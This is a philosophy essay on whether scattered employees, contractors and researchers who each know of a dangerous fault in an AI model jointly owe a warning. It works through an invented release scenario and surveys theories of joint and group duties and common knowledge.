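# Whether dispersed AI staff who each know of a risk share a duty to warn

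## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Moral philosophers disagree about whether people who belong to no common organisation can share a duty. Their usual example is a rescue. *Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) describes a road accident, reported in 2011, in which a motorcyclist was trapped under a burning car. The first few passers-by who tried to lift the car failed, but eight people managed it, and the man lived. None of the eight could have lifted the car alone, so it seems odd to say that any one of them had a duty to lift it. Yet if all of them had walked on, most people would think that they had failed to do something they ought to have done.

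Several people who build, test or study an artificial intelligence (AI) system may each know of a danger in it while having little or no contact with the others who know. The question is whether they then share a duty to warn somebody, stop working or escalate the matter, or whether only individuals and companies can have such duties.

### The twelve

In an invented case, a company plans to release a new AI model in ten days, and twelve people have seen signs of a dangerous fault in it. Six are employees who share a chat. Three of them test the model, and the other three build the product around it. Four are contractors at an outside testing firm who have signed confidentiality agreements that forbid them to discuss the model with outsiders. The last two are researchers with no tie to the company, who see only how the model behaves in a public preview.

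Suppose the fault is that the filter that blocks dangerous requests stops working in very long conversations, and that without the filter the model can give accurate instructions for sabotaging a water treatment plant.

The twelve could warn, refuse or escalate. Warning means telling outsiders who are able to act. Refusing means withholding one's work. Escalating means taking the matter to a higher authority inside or outside the company. The meaning of each act depends on who does it.

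| | Warn | Refuse | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six employees | Tell water utilities, customers or a newspaper what the tests showed | Stop preparing the release, or decline to sign off the tests | Go past their managers to the executive who approves releases, to the board or to a regulator |
| Four contractors | Tell the same outsiders, in breach of their agreements | Stop testing, or decline to deliver a report that clears the model | Go to the head of the testing firm, who can confront the company, or to a regulator |
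| Two researchers | Publish what the preview does, or show it privately to the utilities | Almost nothing to withhold, since they do no work for the company | Write to the company's management or to a regulator |

Telling a regulator might also count as a warning, since a regulator is an outsider who could act. The simplest rule is to classify the act by what the recipient can do. Telling someone who can order the company to delay is an escalation, while telling someone who can only take precautions or spread the news is a warning.

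The table also shows that the people in the case differ in what they know and what they are free to do. The contractors have tested the model closely and are the least free to talk about it. The researchers can speak freely, but they can show only that the preview misbehaves, and the company can answer that the release version will be different. The employees can slow the release themselves, and they can use the chat to find out what their colleagues have seen. Nobody in the case has an easy way to reach all eleven others.

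### Groups that can decide and groups that cannot

The company is a group agent: an organised body that can form decisions of its own. Its board votes, its executives sign things off, and the result stands as the company's decision even if half the staff dislike it. The testing firm is a group agent as well. The twelve are an unstructured group, which means that they have no shared procedure for making decisions. Schwenkenbecher adds that an unstructured group has no identity apart from that of its members. "Group" is a very thin word here. On her loose use of it, a psychologist in China and a dairy farmer in the south of France already make a group, though one with no joint ability if neither knows that the other exists. (Joint ability is the power of several people to bring something about by combining their actions.)

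Philosophers draw the line between the two sorts of group in somewhat different places. In *Abilities and Obligations*, Collins uses a test from the philosopher Carol Rovane. A group is an agent once there is a commitment to making its beliefs, preferences and aims cohere as a single reasoner's would, even if they don't yet cohere. Most companies pass this test easily, but the twelve as they stand do not.

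The employees' chat is harder to classify. In an earlier book, Collins counted quite informal arrangements as decision procedures, such as three friends at the beach talking until they all agree on where to eat. Schwenkenbecher (2020), in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, objects that on that view a few words can change what kind of group people are in, and with it what they owe. Six employees who only swap screenshots of odd test results in the chat remain an unstructured group. If they agree to discuss what to do about the fault until they reach a decision, and to stand by it, they have gone some way towards becoming a small group agent, perhaps within an afternoon. The contractors and the researchers would still be outside it.

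A joint duty is held by several people together, not by any one of them alone or by an organisation on their behalf. Schwenkenbecher's *Getting Our Act Together*, a book-length theory of such duties, describes them as ones that individuals hold "jointly but not as unified collective agents". Holding a joint duty is like playing a duet, a comparison from Schwenkenbecher's *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, because two people can play a duet together but neither can play one alone. A contributory duty is one person's duty to do their part in what the group jointly owes. If the twelve jointly owed a regulator a full account of the fault, one contractor's contributory duty might be to hand over a single set of test logs. Much of the dispute is about whether joint duties exist at all.

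Any duty to warn, whoever holds it, is pro tanto, meaning that weightier considerations can override it. A contractor, for example, has promised confidentiality, and an employee may have a family that depends on her salary. Saying that they have a duty to warn therefore leaves open whether they should warn, all things considered.

### Two principles about who can have a duty

Most of the argument turns on two principles. Philosophers usually treat both as necessary for having a duty, and neither as sufficient.

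The agency principle, in Schwenkenbecher's wording, is that "only agents can hold moral duties". The abstract of Collins's *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties* calls a version of this principle plausible and concludes that only groups with enough structure can have duties to act. If that is right, the company can have a duty to warn, but the twelve as a group cannot. Schwenkenbecher accepts the principle but says that joint duties satisfy it, because the people who hold them are individual agents. Others, including the philosopher Bill Wringe, deny that a group must be an agent to have a duty.

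The capacity principle is the old maxim that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. Schwenkenbecher gives it in two versions:

- For one agent, whether a person or an organised body: if the agent ought to do X, then the agent can do X; and if the agent cannot do X, the agent need not.
- For several agents: if they jointly ought to do X, then they jointly can do X; and if they cannot jointly do X, they need not jointly do it.

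The difference matters in a joint-necessity case, where the outcome needs contributions from two or more people. Suppose a regulator will halt the release only on proof that the filter fails in long conversations, that the instructions it is meant to block are accurate, and that ordinary users have conversations long enough to get past it. Suppose also that the employees can prove only the first, the contractors only the second, and the researchers only the third, from the public's use of the preview. Then none of the twelve can get the release halted alone. On the one-agent version alone, it follows that none of them has a duty to get it halted, and since the twelve together are not an agent, they don't have that duty as a group either. Each might still have a smaller duty, such as sending in the proof they have.

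When "ought implies can" is applied to several agents, employees, contractors and researchers can have a joint duty to warn only if they can give the warning together. Meeting this condition does not show that they have the duty. As Schwenkenbecher stresses, "can" does not imply "ought", and strangers could do countless things together that they have no duty to do. What counts as being jointly able is also debatable when some of those involved have never heard of the others.

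### Having a duty and being to blame

In the ten days before the release, the twelve can ask what they ought to do. After it, when the model may have caused some harm, other people will ask who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* notes that most philosophers who write about collective responsibility mean the backward-looking kind, which concerns blame, though interest has grown in the forward-looking kind, which concerns what people ought to do. The two questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ.

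Someone can fail in a duty even if no harm follows. If the company finds the fault by itself on day nine and delays the release, an employee who should have spoken up but kept quiet has still done wrong. Schwenkenbecher says the same of a passer-by who leaves the burning car before she can be certain that enough others will help, even if the others then manage without her. People can also do their duty and still not prevent the harm. Suppose the twelve take the fault to the board, with the evidence in good order, and the model is released on schedule anyway. On Schwenkenbecher's account they have done their duty, because the duty was to try to stop the danger, and nobody can have a duty to succeed whatever the circumstances.

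Being excused for failing in a duty is also different from never having had it. According to Collins, a person with an excuse still has some reason to regret, apologise or make amends, while a person who never had the duty has no such reason. For example, a contractor who had agreed to send her logs to a regulator but was in hospital that day has an excuse, and she would naturally want to send them when she got out.

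Some philosophers tie blame even less closely to duty. De Haan (2021), in *On the Relation Between Collective Responsibility and Collective Duties*, argues that a group that is not an agent can be collectively responsible for something without having broken any duty it held as a group. *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (2020) calls it commonplace to blame a group even where no member is individually to blame. So the feeling, after the release, that "they" should be ashamed of themselves is some evidence of a joint duty, but not conclusive evidence.

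### What the twelve know, and what they know about each other

"They all knew" can mean several things. The definitions here follow those of the computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990), who applied them in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* to machines that can act only on their own information and the messages they receive. Under these definitions, only true things can be known, so the fault is real in each of the following variants.

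In the first variant the twelve have distributed knowledge, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled what each of them knows. The employees know only that the filter fails in long conversations. The contractors, who tested the model with the filter switched off, know that the sabotage instructions are accurate. The researchers know that people already hold very long conversations with the preview. Together these facts entail that the public will be able to get working instructions, but nobody has put them together. An employee in this variant may sincerely think that she has found a minor bug, and it is hard to see how she could owe anyone a warning about sabotage. She might have an earlier duty, though, to help find out about the risk. Schwenkenbecher suggests in *How we fail to know* that people can have duties to find things out together when none of them could do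 so alone.

In a different version of the case, each of the twelve has separately worked out the whole danger. They then have mutual knowledge, which means that everyone in the group knows the fact but may not know that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, and each may think she is the only one who has heard. A contractor in this position may think she is the only person who knows, and so consider only what she could achieve alone. Or she may assume that the company's own staff must have noticed and are dealing with the danger. Everything she has seen is consistent with both guesses.

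In the last variant all twelve join one call, and a member of the testing team sets out the fault while everyone listens and can see everyone else listening. The danger is now common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If E(f) stands for "everyone in the group knows f", common knowledge of f is the whole unending series

E(f), and E(E(f)), and E(E(E(f))), and so on.

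Common knowledge is also mutual knowledge, and mutual knowledge is also distributed knowledge, but the reverse is not true in either case.

The call can matter even though everyone on it already knew about the fault, because it lets each of them know that the others know. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. So both know that at least one child is muddy. Their father repeatedly asks whether either can prove that they are muddy themselves. If he only asks, neither ever can. But suppose he first announces, in front of both, that at least one of them is muddy. Both say no to his first question. Alice then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy, and she can say so when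 their father asks again. Bob reasons the same way. The announcement told the children a fact they both already knew, but it changed what each knew about the other's knowledge. Telling each child privately would not have done this.

An executive who phoned each of the twelve privately to confirm the fault would be like the whispering father. Each person would be surer of the fault but would learn nothing about the other eleven. The group call makes the danger common knowledge, but it doesn't settle what anyone will do about it. For that, the twelve would need a plan, or at least good reason to expect one another to act.

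Group knowledge also depends on which group we mean. In the original case, a post in the chat may give the six employees something close to common knowledge, if each can assume that the others read it. The contractors might not know what the post says.

### Four answers

There are four main views about what the twelve owe:

- Unorganised people can have a joint duty, so the twelve may together owe a warning that none of them owes alone, and each then owes a part in it.
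- Only a person or body that can make decisions can have a duty, so the twelve as a group owe nothing, and any duties there are must fall to individuals or to organised bodies.
- Each person who knows of the danger has a duty of their own to speak, whatever the other eleven do.
- The duty belongs to the company, which can decide and which controls the release, and the people around it owe only what their roles require of them.

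## The view that unorganised people can owe a warning together

### Held's bystanders

Much of the writing on unorganised groups starts from the philosopher Virginia Held's 1970 paper, *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* In her best-known case, a few strangers in a subway car watch one person beat another to death, and nobody intervenes. Held says that if it was extremely probable that two or more of them acting together would have subdued the attacker without serious injury to themselves, we would hold the random collection morally responsible for failing to act as a group.

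She makes a weaker charge when only an organised group could have done what the situation called for. Perhaps none of the individuals is then responsible for leaving it undone, but all of them may be responsible for not organising. Which charge would fit the twelve depends on what a warning requires. If a regulator needs only three pieces of proof, and the twelve already have all three between them, their silence would be a failure to act. If they would first have to agree on how bad the fault is, whom to tell and who should break a confidentiality agreement, it is fairer to say that they failed to organise.

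Held also claims that every member is responsible for whatever the collection is responsible for, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid (2016) objects to this in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, using a version of the case in which the attacker is stronger than any single passenger. A passenger can't be responsible for not subduing him, because she couldn't have done it alone. Nor did she have to go to the victim's aid alone, since that would have been dangerous. She may well be responsible for not trying to organise the others, but that is her own failing, and Held wanted a failing of the whole collection.

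Schmid then imagines a passenger who calls the police, looks round the car and asks aloud for help, while everyone avoids her eye. The passengers have still failed to act as a group, and she is one of them, since the others should have acted with her. Yet she has done nothing wrong. An employee who wrote in the chat that they all had to take the fault to the board, and got no reply, would be in the same position. So if the twelve do owe something together, the blame for not doing it can't always be divided among all twelve.

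Schmid's own solution is that a collection of strangers can be responsible if they are jointly aware of what "we" are failing to do. One condition of this awareness is joint attention. Passengers in a subway car can easily meet it, but six people in a chat, four at a testing firm and two at home with a public preview, probably cannot.

### From the joint duty to each person's part

Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, agrees with Held that the bystanders failed in a duty, but denies that the duty belonged to the group. Under the agency principle, only agents can have duties, and the group is not an agent. Schwenkenbecher argues instead that the bystanders themselves had the duty jointly.

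Her theory starts from an account of joint action that she takes from the philosophers Philip Pettit and David Schweikard. Several people perform a joint action when each intends that they do it together, intends to do their own part, believes that the others intend to do theirs, and intends to do their part because of that belief. They must also believe in common that these conditions hold. Four people lifting a table meet these requirements without forming a new agent, but people who contribute to the same result by accident do not meet them.

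The passers-by at the burning car could act jointly in this sense. The trapped motorcyclist would die if they didn't, no ambulance could come in time, and it was obvious what to do. Schwenkenbecher concludes that they jointly ought to lift the car. Each of them therefore has a contributory duty to put their hands against the car and push.

People who share a duty can contribute in different ways. In another of Schwenkenbecher's cases, five passers-by find a badly injured driver. Two keep other cars away, one phones for help, and the other two pull the driver out and give first aid. The twelve would be more like these five than like the eight who lifted the car. A tester could supply a recording of the filter failing, a contractor the logs of her tests, and a researcher evidence of how people use the preview.

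On Schwenkenbecher's account, a person has a contributory duty if all of the following are true:

- The group has a joint duty.
- She has good reason to believe that it has one.
- She has no good reason to believe that too few others would contribute, or that enough others are contributing already.

The last condition is worded negatively, so a contractor who has no idea whether the employees would come forward still has a duty to do her part. Having no idea is not a good reason to believe that they won't. Schwenkenbecher gives the example of six bystanders to an attack that takes four people to stop. If all six stand still, none of them has reason to think that she is one of the two who aren't needed, so each has to step in. Similarly, any of the three testers could prove that the filter fails, but until one of them does, none can assume that it is somebody else's job.

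The condition also means that people can owe less because they are known to be timid. If everyone at the company is visibly afraid for their job, each of the twelve has good reason to expect silence from the rest, so none of them has a contributory duty. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already raised this problem, and Schwenkenbecher endorses his solution. She adds that people can still be blamed if they don't care to find out whether others would join in, or if they give others no reason to think that they themselves would.

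### Before anyone knows whether there is a joint duty

On the first of the ten days, none of the twelve can tell whether these conditions hold. Schwenkenbecher has an ordered list of what each person owes when a situation clearly requires cooperation:

1. Find out whether there is a joint duty.
2. If there is one, do your part.
3. If there isn't, either help to make joint action possible, so that there can be a joint duty, or do whatever else you can to help. Choose whichever looks more likely to succeed.

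One of the testers could find out simply by asking in the chat what the others have seen and whether they would take it further. She might also learn which manager deals with the outside testing firm. The contractors' agreements forbid them to talk to outsiders, but not to the company's own staff, so a contractor could ask her contact there whether anyone else is worried. It is much harder for the researchers, who may guess that the company has testers but have no names. Perhaps the most they can do is write to the company, or publish a short note and see who replies.

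Suppose the six employees discover that they agree, and that their evidence would be enough to persuade the executive who approves releases. They now have a joint duty to escalate, and each has a part in it, provided they would not have to sacrifice too much. But if only the contractors have persuasive evidence, and nobody has found a way to reach them, there is no joint duty to present that evidence yet. The third item on the list then applies to the employees. They can keep looking for the contractors, which seems sensible on day two but much less so on day eight, or go to the executive with what they have.

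Acting alone can get in the way of acting together. Schwenkenbecher describes a bystander who leaves the scene of an attack to call the police from a phone booth. Fewer people are then left to intervene, and the police may arrive too late. Similarly, an employee who sends screenshots to a newspaper on the first day might make a joint warning harder if the company responds by closing the chat and cutting off the testers' access. But joint action is harder to start and more likely to fail, and Schwenkenbecher accepts that acting alone may be right in an urgent case. Once it is clear that too few people will join in, a person usually has to do what she can alone.

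The first item on the list is a duty that each person has individually. So even someone who believes in joint duties thinks each of the twelve owes something from the start, whether or not the others ever get in touch. The dispute is about whether getting in touch adds a further duty.

### Why believe in joint duties?

An individualist can describe the burning car case without shared duties. On this reading, each passer-by ought to help people communicate, suggest what to do, and push if others are pushing. Nobody has a duty to lift the car, because no agent there can lift it. Schwenkenbecher offers several reasons to reject this reading.

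One problem with the individualist view is that it leaves nobody with the duty to save the motorcyclist. If everyone walks on and he dies, the individualist can accuse each person of not doing her part, but can't accuse anyone of failing to save him. Schwenkenbecher thinks this is wrong, because people who hurry away knowing that someone will probably die as a result are to blame for the death.

Many people will share that reaction, but it doesn't settle whether the passers-by had a joint duty. If de Haan is right that a group can be responsible without having broken a duty of its own, we could blame them for the death and still doubt that they had one. Collins would keep the duties individual. As Björnsson summarises her in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, talk of a duty held by a group without a decision procedure is really talk of each member's "coordination duties".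 The individualist can also argue that each person's failing is serious, even if it seems trivial beside letting a dangerous model out. If the twelve stay silent, each may have done no worse than not send an email, but that is a serious failing if the email might have helped to protect a city's water.

Schwenkenbecher takes another argument from Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*: a shared duty can explain why individuals have the duties they do. The tester owes a recording, the contractor owes logs and the researcher owes usage evidence. If the twelve together owe the regulator a full account of the fault, that duty explains all three. Without it, the three seem unconnected. Schwenkenbecher also reports Wringe's point that the shared duty can stay the same when the people who share it change. If the contractor leaves on day four and a colleague takes over her files, the colleague now owes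 the logs, but the group still owes the regulator the same account.

An opponent could reply that each person has a duty to cooperate when helping requires cooperation. This theory looks simpler because it needs only one kind of duty. According to Schwenkenbecher, Wringe answers that nobody can tell which theory is simpler until both have been worked out in detail. He also suggests that a collective obligation may be a familiar kind of obligation with an unfamiliar kind of holder.

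The danger itself could partly explain how the twelve people's duties are connected, though. They all concern the same water treatment plants, and perhaps that is connection enough. But the danger alone can't explain how the duties fit together, such as why a second tester may stop once the first has sent the recording, or why the contractor should send her logs rather than another copy of the recording. To explain that, we have to ask what the twelve could achieve together, but each of them can ask that question for herself and then decide what to send. Wringe's argument is a good reason for the twelve to think in terms of a common plan, but a weaker reason for saying that they have a duty in common.

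Schwenkenbecher also argues that the duty to save the motorcyclist by cooperating can't be an individual one. People can't have a duty to do something outside their control, and no individual controls whether others cooperate. So if anyone has the duty, several people must have it jointly.

This is the least convincing of Schwenkenbecher's arguments. It does show that no contractor can be bound to secure the employees' cooperation. But a contractor can ask for it, offer her own evidence and promise to stand by the others, all of which is within her control. Most of the duties Schwenkenbecher lists are of this kind, and on her account a joint duty is itself only a duty to try. If trying is enough for eight people, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be enough for one. A defender might answer that one person's trying only makes sense given what several people could do together. That may be right,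 but the defence then rests on the argument about explanation.

### Whose duty is it?

Philosophers who accept that unorganised people can owe something together disagree about who owes it. Schwenkenbecher holds that the individuals owe it jointly, while Wringe holds that the group owes it, even if the group is not an agent. He counts many things as groups, including the people who share an office, the inhabitants of a village and the witnesses to the murder of Kitty Genovese (a New York killing that became a standard example of bystanders doing nothing). He does not think that every collection of people can have obligations.

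Wringe's evidence is what a reasonably reflective person with no interest in philosophy would say about a case. He admits that such people may contradict themselves, and may even be morally corrupt, but he thinks what they say deserves some weight. After a disaster, such a person might well say of the twelve, "they should have warned someone", which supports Wringe's view, and a moment later, "one of them should have said something", which supports the individualist's view just as well.

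The obvious objection is the agency principle, which holds that only agents can have obligations. Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, argues that considerations of agency are not a good reason to doubt that some obligations fall on everyone in the world. As Schwenkenbecher reports the argument, Wringe distinguishes the addressee of an obligation from its subject, and so allows people to hold a duty that only a collective agent could discharge. The twelve might then owe a warning now, even if only a committee they have yet to form could deliver it. Schwenkenbecher rejects this for the world's population, because its members have no real way of acting jointly.

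Wringe does hold that collective obligations cannot differ between two possible worlds unless someone's individual obligations differ too. So no possible world matches ours in what every individual owes but differs in whether the twelve owe a warning together. A sceptic will wonder what the collective obligation adds, and Wringe again answers that it explains the individual ones. In *What Can We Do?*, Wringe (2025) argues that people who could have helped to prevent a harm can rightly feel a kind of collective regret afterwards, even if no agent was able to prevent it at the time, provided they could have formed one that was.

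Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, also says that the group has the duty, but he keeps the agency principle by counting the group as an agent. He points out that an agent is just something that can act, so a group of strangers that can act is an agent, however disorganised it may be. He uses a case of Collins's in which people on a beach can reach a drowning swimmer only by forming a human chain. Suppose they talk frantically but fail to find a way in time, and the swimmer drowns. We would say that they tried to save him. But none of them individually tried to save him, because each knew that she couldn't; she only tried to help. Aas concludes that the group itself must have tried. He calls the argument presumptive, and it does depend heavily on how we read "they". Schwenkenbecher could say that several people jointly tried to save him, which fits the sentence equally well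 and needs no extra agent.

Aas is more persuasive on what members owe. He imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who could get rid of him only by acting together, and who are too closely watched to make a plan. A guard who struck first and got no support would suffer horribly, so no guard has to strike first. But each guard ought to be prepared to join in if he becomes sure enough that the others will. If some of them are secretly unwilling, they fail in their duty even though nobody ever makes an attempt. The willing ones have done all that they had to. Aas conjectures that a group has a duty to do something if and only if:

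- its members each ought to be prepared to do their part, should they become sufficiently certain that enough others will do theirs; and
- if they are all prepared in this way, the group is sufficiently likely to do it.

This helps with the case of the twelve frightened people. A contractor who expects everyone else to keep quiet need not send her logs alone, but she ought to be ready to send them if an employee shows her that the others will take part. If she would have refused even then, she has failed in her duty.

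However, people can't see whether others are ready to act, so twelve people could all be ready and never find out. Aas replies that if people must signal or organise before they can act together, being ready to act includes being ready to do that. He gives the example of German army officers under Hitler, who might have had to give up old ideas of honour and become willing to lie in order to plot against him. Contractors might likewise have to rethink what loyalty to a client requires. But on Aas's account, each person need only be willing to take these earlier steps if others will, and he doesn't say who must go first.

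*Essentially Shared Obligations* (Björnsson 2014) argues that people can share an obligation without forming a group agent or acting jointly. In one example, Alice, Bertha and Claudia live around a lake and have just learned that the solvent they use on their boats is killing the fish. The fish will survive if at least two of the three stop using it. If none of them is going to stop, no one of them can save the fish alone, and if all of them are going to stop, the fish will survive whatever any one of them does. In both cases it is unclear whether any one woman has an obligation to save the fish, but together they seem to have one.

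Björnsson then changes the story so that each woman, though convinced that the fish will die anyway, stops polluting because she doesn't want to be complicit, and the fish survive. The women have not acted jointly, since none of them meant to act with the others, but they have done what they together ought to do. The same could happen with the twelve. An employee, a contractor and a researcher might each send the regulator a piece of proof only to ease their consciences, and the regulator might combine the three pieces and stop the release.

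In another variation, each woman believes that she is the only polluter, and Björnsson suggests that all three would still be to blame if the fish died. His version is therefore the most useful for people scattered across an industry, because they might share an obligation without knowing that the others exist. Schwenkenbecher's 2014 paper rules out such an obligation, on the grounds that people who don't know of one another cannot act jointly.

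People who are each obliged to bring about the same result still don't necessarily share an obligation. In Björnsson's example, Joe has promised Eve that she will be met at the station, and Jill has separately promised Adam that Eve will be met. Both must see that it happens, but they don't share an obligation, because Jill can keep her promise while Joe breaks his. Likewise, a tester whose contract requires her to report faults and a contractor whose firm has promised to report them don't share an obligation merely because both reports would be about the same filter.

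Björnsson's version gives an awkward result if each woman knows that the other two will never stop, and that if she stopped alone the fish would die slightly sooner. She then has no reason to stop, and perhaps an obligation not to, yet Björnsson holds that the three still share an obligation to save the fish. That may be a fair judgement on them, but it wouldn't help Alice decide what to do. He says he wants to make sense of shared obligations, not to work out what people should do when they are unsure of one another. Schwenkenbecher's list is more useful to anyone among the twelve who is deciding what to do.

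### Are colleagues a random group?

Schwenkenbecher concluded in 2014 that people in random groups seldom acquire joint duties. To acquire one, they need a concrete goal, and it must be clear who belongs to the group. They must also be able to act together fairly easily, and each person must have an obvious task that doesn't demand a disproportionate sacrifice. Few groups meet all of these conditions, and those that do are mostly small. People who live in different cities and don't know each other may have some ability to act together, but we can't assume they do.

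Her later book, *Getting Our Act Together*, allows that more groups can have collective obligations. Dozens of commuters in Perth tilted a train to free a trapped man, and millions of people stayed at home in 2020 to slow the coronavirus. Schwenkenbecher says that there is a sense in which both groups had a collective obligation. On her account, people may have one if they have reason to believe that their efforts would do most good as part of a collective effort, and if they can find individual ways of contributing that are compatible. She warns that the conclusions are much less clear-cut for large problems than for small ones.

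Whether the 2014 conclusion covers people who work in the same industry depends on what "random" means. Schwenkenbecher uses it interchangeably with "unstructured", and in that sense the twelve are a random group. But her 2013 examples are people in a supermarket queue, in a lift or at the scene of an accident, who will probably never meet again. People in the same industry, by contrast, share a technical vocabulary, often know who works on what, and may have met at conferences or worked for one another's employers. A tester at the company might well be able to name the firm that does the outside testing, and perhaps somebody who works there.

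The philosopher Larry May's distinction suits them better. As Schwenkenbecher reports it, he separates random collections, which have too little potential leadership to organise themselves, from putative groups, which are not organised but could be. The six employees are clearly a putative group, since one of them only has to propose a meeting. The contractors could probably join them through whoever manages the contract. The researchers are doubtful cases because nobody at the company knows they have noticed anything.

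Being colleagues can also make joint action harder. The strangers at the burning car could shout to each other, and none of them had promised confidentiality or worked for a rival. People in one industry may be better informed than a crowd of strangers but less free to use what they know, because they may be under confidentiality agreements, work for competing companies, and worry about their next job.

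Under the 2014 conditions, the employees could easily have a joint duty, and the twelve could acquire one during the ten days if the messages got through. The whole industry could not have one, because the members of a group like "everyone who has ever seen a fault like this" could not find each other or even know that they belonged to it. Schwenkenbecher also would not want such a group to deal with every fault as it came up. She says that bystanders who keep running into violence keep acquiring duties to help, but that if the problem is a general lack of public safety, the remedy is mainly a matter for institutions.

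## The view that only those who can decide have duties

The philosopher Stephanie Collins agrees that unorganised people can achieve things together, but denies that the group they make up can have a duty to. Her *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of a book she published in 2019, gives the argument in three lines:

1. Anything that can have duties is able to make decisions.
2. Groups that are not agents are unable to make decisions.
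3. So groups that are not agents cannot have duties.

If she is right, "the twelve ought to warn the regulator" is less false than confused, because it assigns a duty to a group that cannot make decisions. Each of the twelve may still have duties, and half of the book's main chapters deal with what individuals owe because of the groups they are in.

### Why a duty needs a decision

In the book, Collins supported her first premise with an argument about praise. She argued that someone who fulfils a duty deserves moral praise, that deserving it requires acting for the reasons that made the act right, and that this involves a decision. Björnsson replies with the case of Fara, who is destitute and finds that a stranger has left a wallet on the seat beside her. It never occurs to her to keep it, so she hasn't decided not to steal, yet she seems to deserve praise for not stealing. If we stretch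 the word "decision" to cover her, then strangers on a beach who form a human chain, each following the last, may have made a decision too.

Collins answers in *Group Duties: Response to Critics* that Fara deserves praise only if she once made some relevant decision, such as a decision to be the sort of person who doesn't steal. But her later paper, *Abilities and Obligations*, doesn't rely on the argument about praise. It starts from the way people treat one another. We make demands of adults and give them advice, assuming that they can decide how to respond, but we don't make demands of infants or volcanoes. Duties exist to guide what people do, and they can do that only through people's decisions.

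A duty can work like this even if its holder hasn't noticed it. A contractor may not realise what her logs prove, but a colleague can explain it to her, and she can then decide whether to send them. On Collins's view, nobody could explain anything to the twelve as a group, only to each of them individually.

### What would count as a decision by the twelve?

Collins considers three ways in which an unorganised group might seem to make a decision, and rejects them all.

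Suppose each of the twelve separately decides that they will get the release halted. These are twelve decisions with the same content, and each person controls only her own. Anything we could explain by saying that the twelve decided is better explained by saying that each of them decided. A majority could not decide for the rest unless the group had a rule that majorities decide, and a group with such a rule already has some of what makes a group an agent.

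Suppose they argue about it on an internet forum until everybody agrees. Some will have persuaded others, but each person has still made her own decision. Even someone who posts "I'll do whatever the rest of you do" has only decided to copy the others' individual decisions.

The hardest case comes from the philosopher David Velleman. A tester tells a contractor, "I'll go to the regulator if you will", and the contractor answers, "Then I will." What each does now depends on both statements, so they seem to have settled the matter together. Collins points out that a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does has not made a decision jointly with the driver in front. Velleman can reply that his speakers, unlike the drivers, spoke openly and one answered the other. Collins accepts this difference but says the exchange only causes what the two people do, and not every cause of an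 action is a decision.

This last step is hard to accept, because most people would say that the tester and the contractor had decided to go to the regulator. They may also have met the undemanding standards for a decision in Collins's book. So the argument applies more strongly to the twelve before they talk than after.

Björnsson argues that if strangers become able to decide as soon as one of them proposes a plan and the others agree, they seem to have been able to decide all along. In her response to critics, Collins says that they were only able to become a group that could decide, and that a group must already be able to decide to have a duty.

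### Abilities without duties

Collins thinks an unorganised group can do little, but she grants that it has some abilities. Her example is a forest path worn by thousands of people walking the same way over the years. Nobody planned the path or could have made it alone, but it exists because of what people chose to do, not because of how the plants happened to grow. Collins thinks we should say that the walkers were able to make the path, because saying so marks that difference.

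Another of her examples is closer to the case of the twelve. Two journalists work independently, and each knows a different scandalous fact about the government. If both facts came out, the government would fall, so together the two are able to bring it down. Any larger group that includes them is also able to, even all of humanity, since everyone else need only stay out of the way. Such an ability is so easy to have that it clearly doesn't create a duty.

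Wringe explained the duties of individuals by a shared duty. In her response to critics, Collins says that the value of the outcome, together with the group's ability to produce it, is enough to explain them. On this account, the tester has a duty to provide the recording because a recording, logs and evidence of use would together get the release halted, which would protect people's water. This is a good reply because it accounts for how the three contributions fit together without adding a duty that belongs to all twelve.

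Holly Lawford-Smith, in *What 'We'?* (2015), denies that unorganised groups have either abilities or duties. As Blomberg and Petersson report her argument in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* (2020), a duty requires a kind of ability that belongs only to something that can try, and only a single agent can try. On this view, a contractor can try to get her logs to the regulator, but the twelve as a group can't try to get the release halted. Blomberg and Petersson reply, following Aas, that several people try to do something together if each tries to do her part.

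Lawford-Smith also holds that nobody has a duty to bring about something they don't control. Collins thinks this is too strong. It would rule out many duties. Even a single employee with complete proof of the fault would have no duty to get the regulator to act, because they don't control what the regulator does with the proof.

### Does the argument reach a group of twelve?

Collins applies the argument to Schwenkenbecher's joint duties too, even though individuals hold these duties and can make decisions. She imagines a giant loudspeaker in the sky telling humanity to halt climate change. Anyone who heard it, she argues, would feel that the speaker had overestimated them. They could do nothing with the command as it stood, so it could not guide them as a duty should.

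But Collins limits this reply to very large groups, such as humanity or everyone who emits carbon. She allows that joint duties may be more plausible for two people, and takes no position on small groups in general. The argument in her 2019 book is not limited to very large groups.

If the test is whether a demand can guide the people who hear it, a group of twelve is much closer to a pair than to all of humanity. If somebody on a group call said "you have to get this release halted", a tester would probably start looking for her recording. But the same words would be nearly useless to a contractor who didn't know who else had seen the fault, even though there were only eleven others. The twelve could therefore fail the test on the first day and pass it on the third.

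### Three kinds of group

In *The Tripartite Model* (2019), the first chapter of the book, Collins sorts all groups into three kinds:

- A collective is a group agent, such as a state, with a more or less rational decision procedure that can take moral considerations into account.
- A coalition has no such procedure, but its members want the same thing, it is out in the open that they do, and they are disposed to work with one another to get it. Environmentalists are a coalition.
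- A combination is any other collection of agents, such as the people in a pub, or "me, you, and Shakespeare".

On this view, a group can have duties of its own only if it is a collective, which means meeting three conditions. Its members must be committed, at least tacitly, to going along with the results of the group's decision-making procedure. That procedure must draw on what the members say and do, but be distinct from the way any of them decides for herself. And carrying out the group's decisions must require members to act in ways that also count as the group acting.

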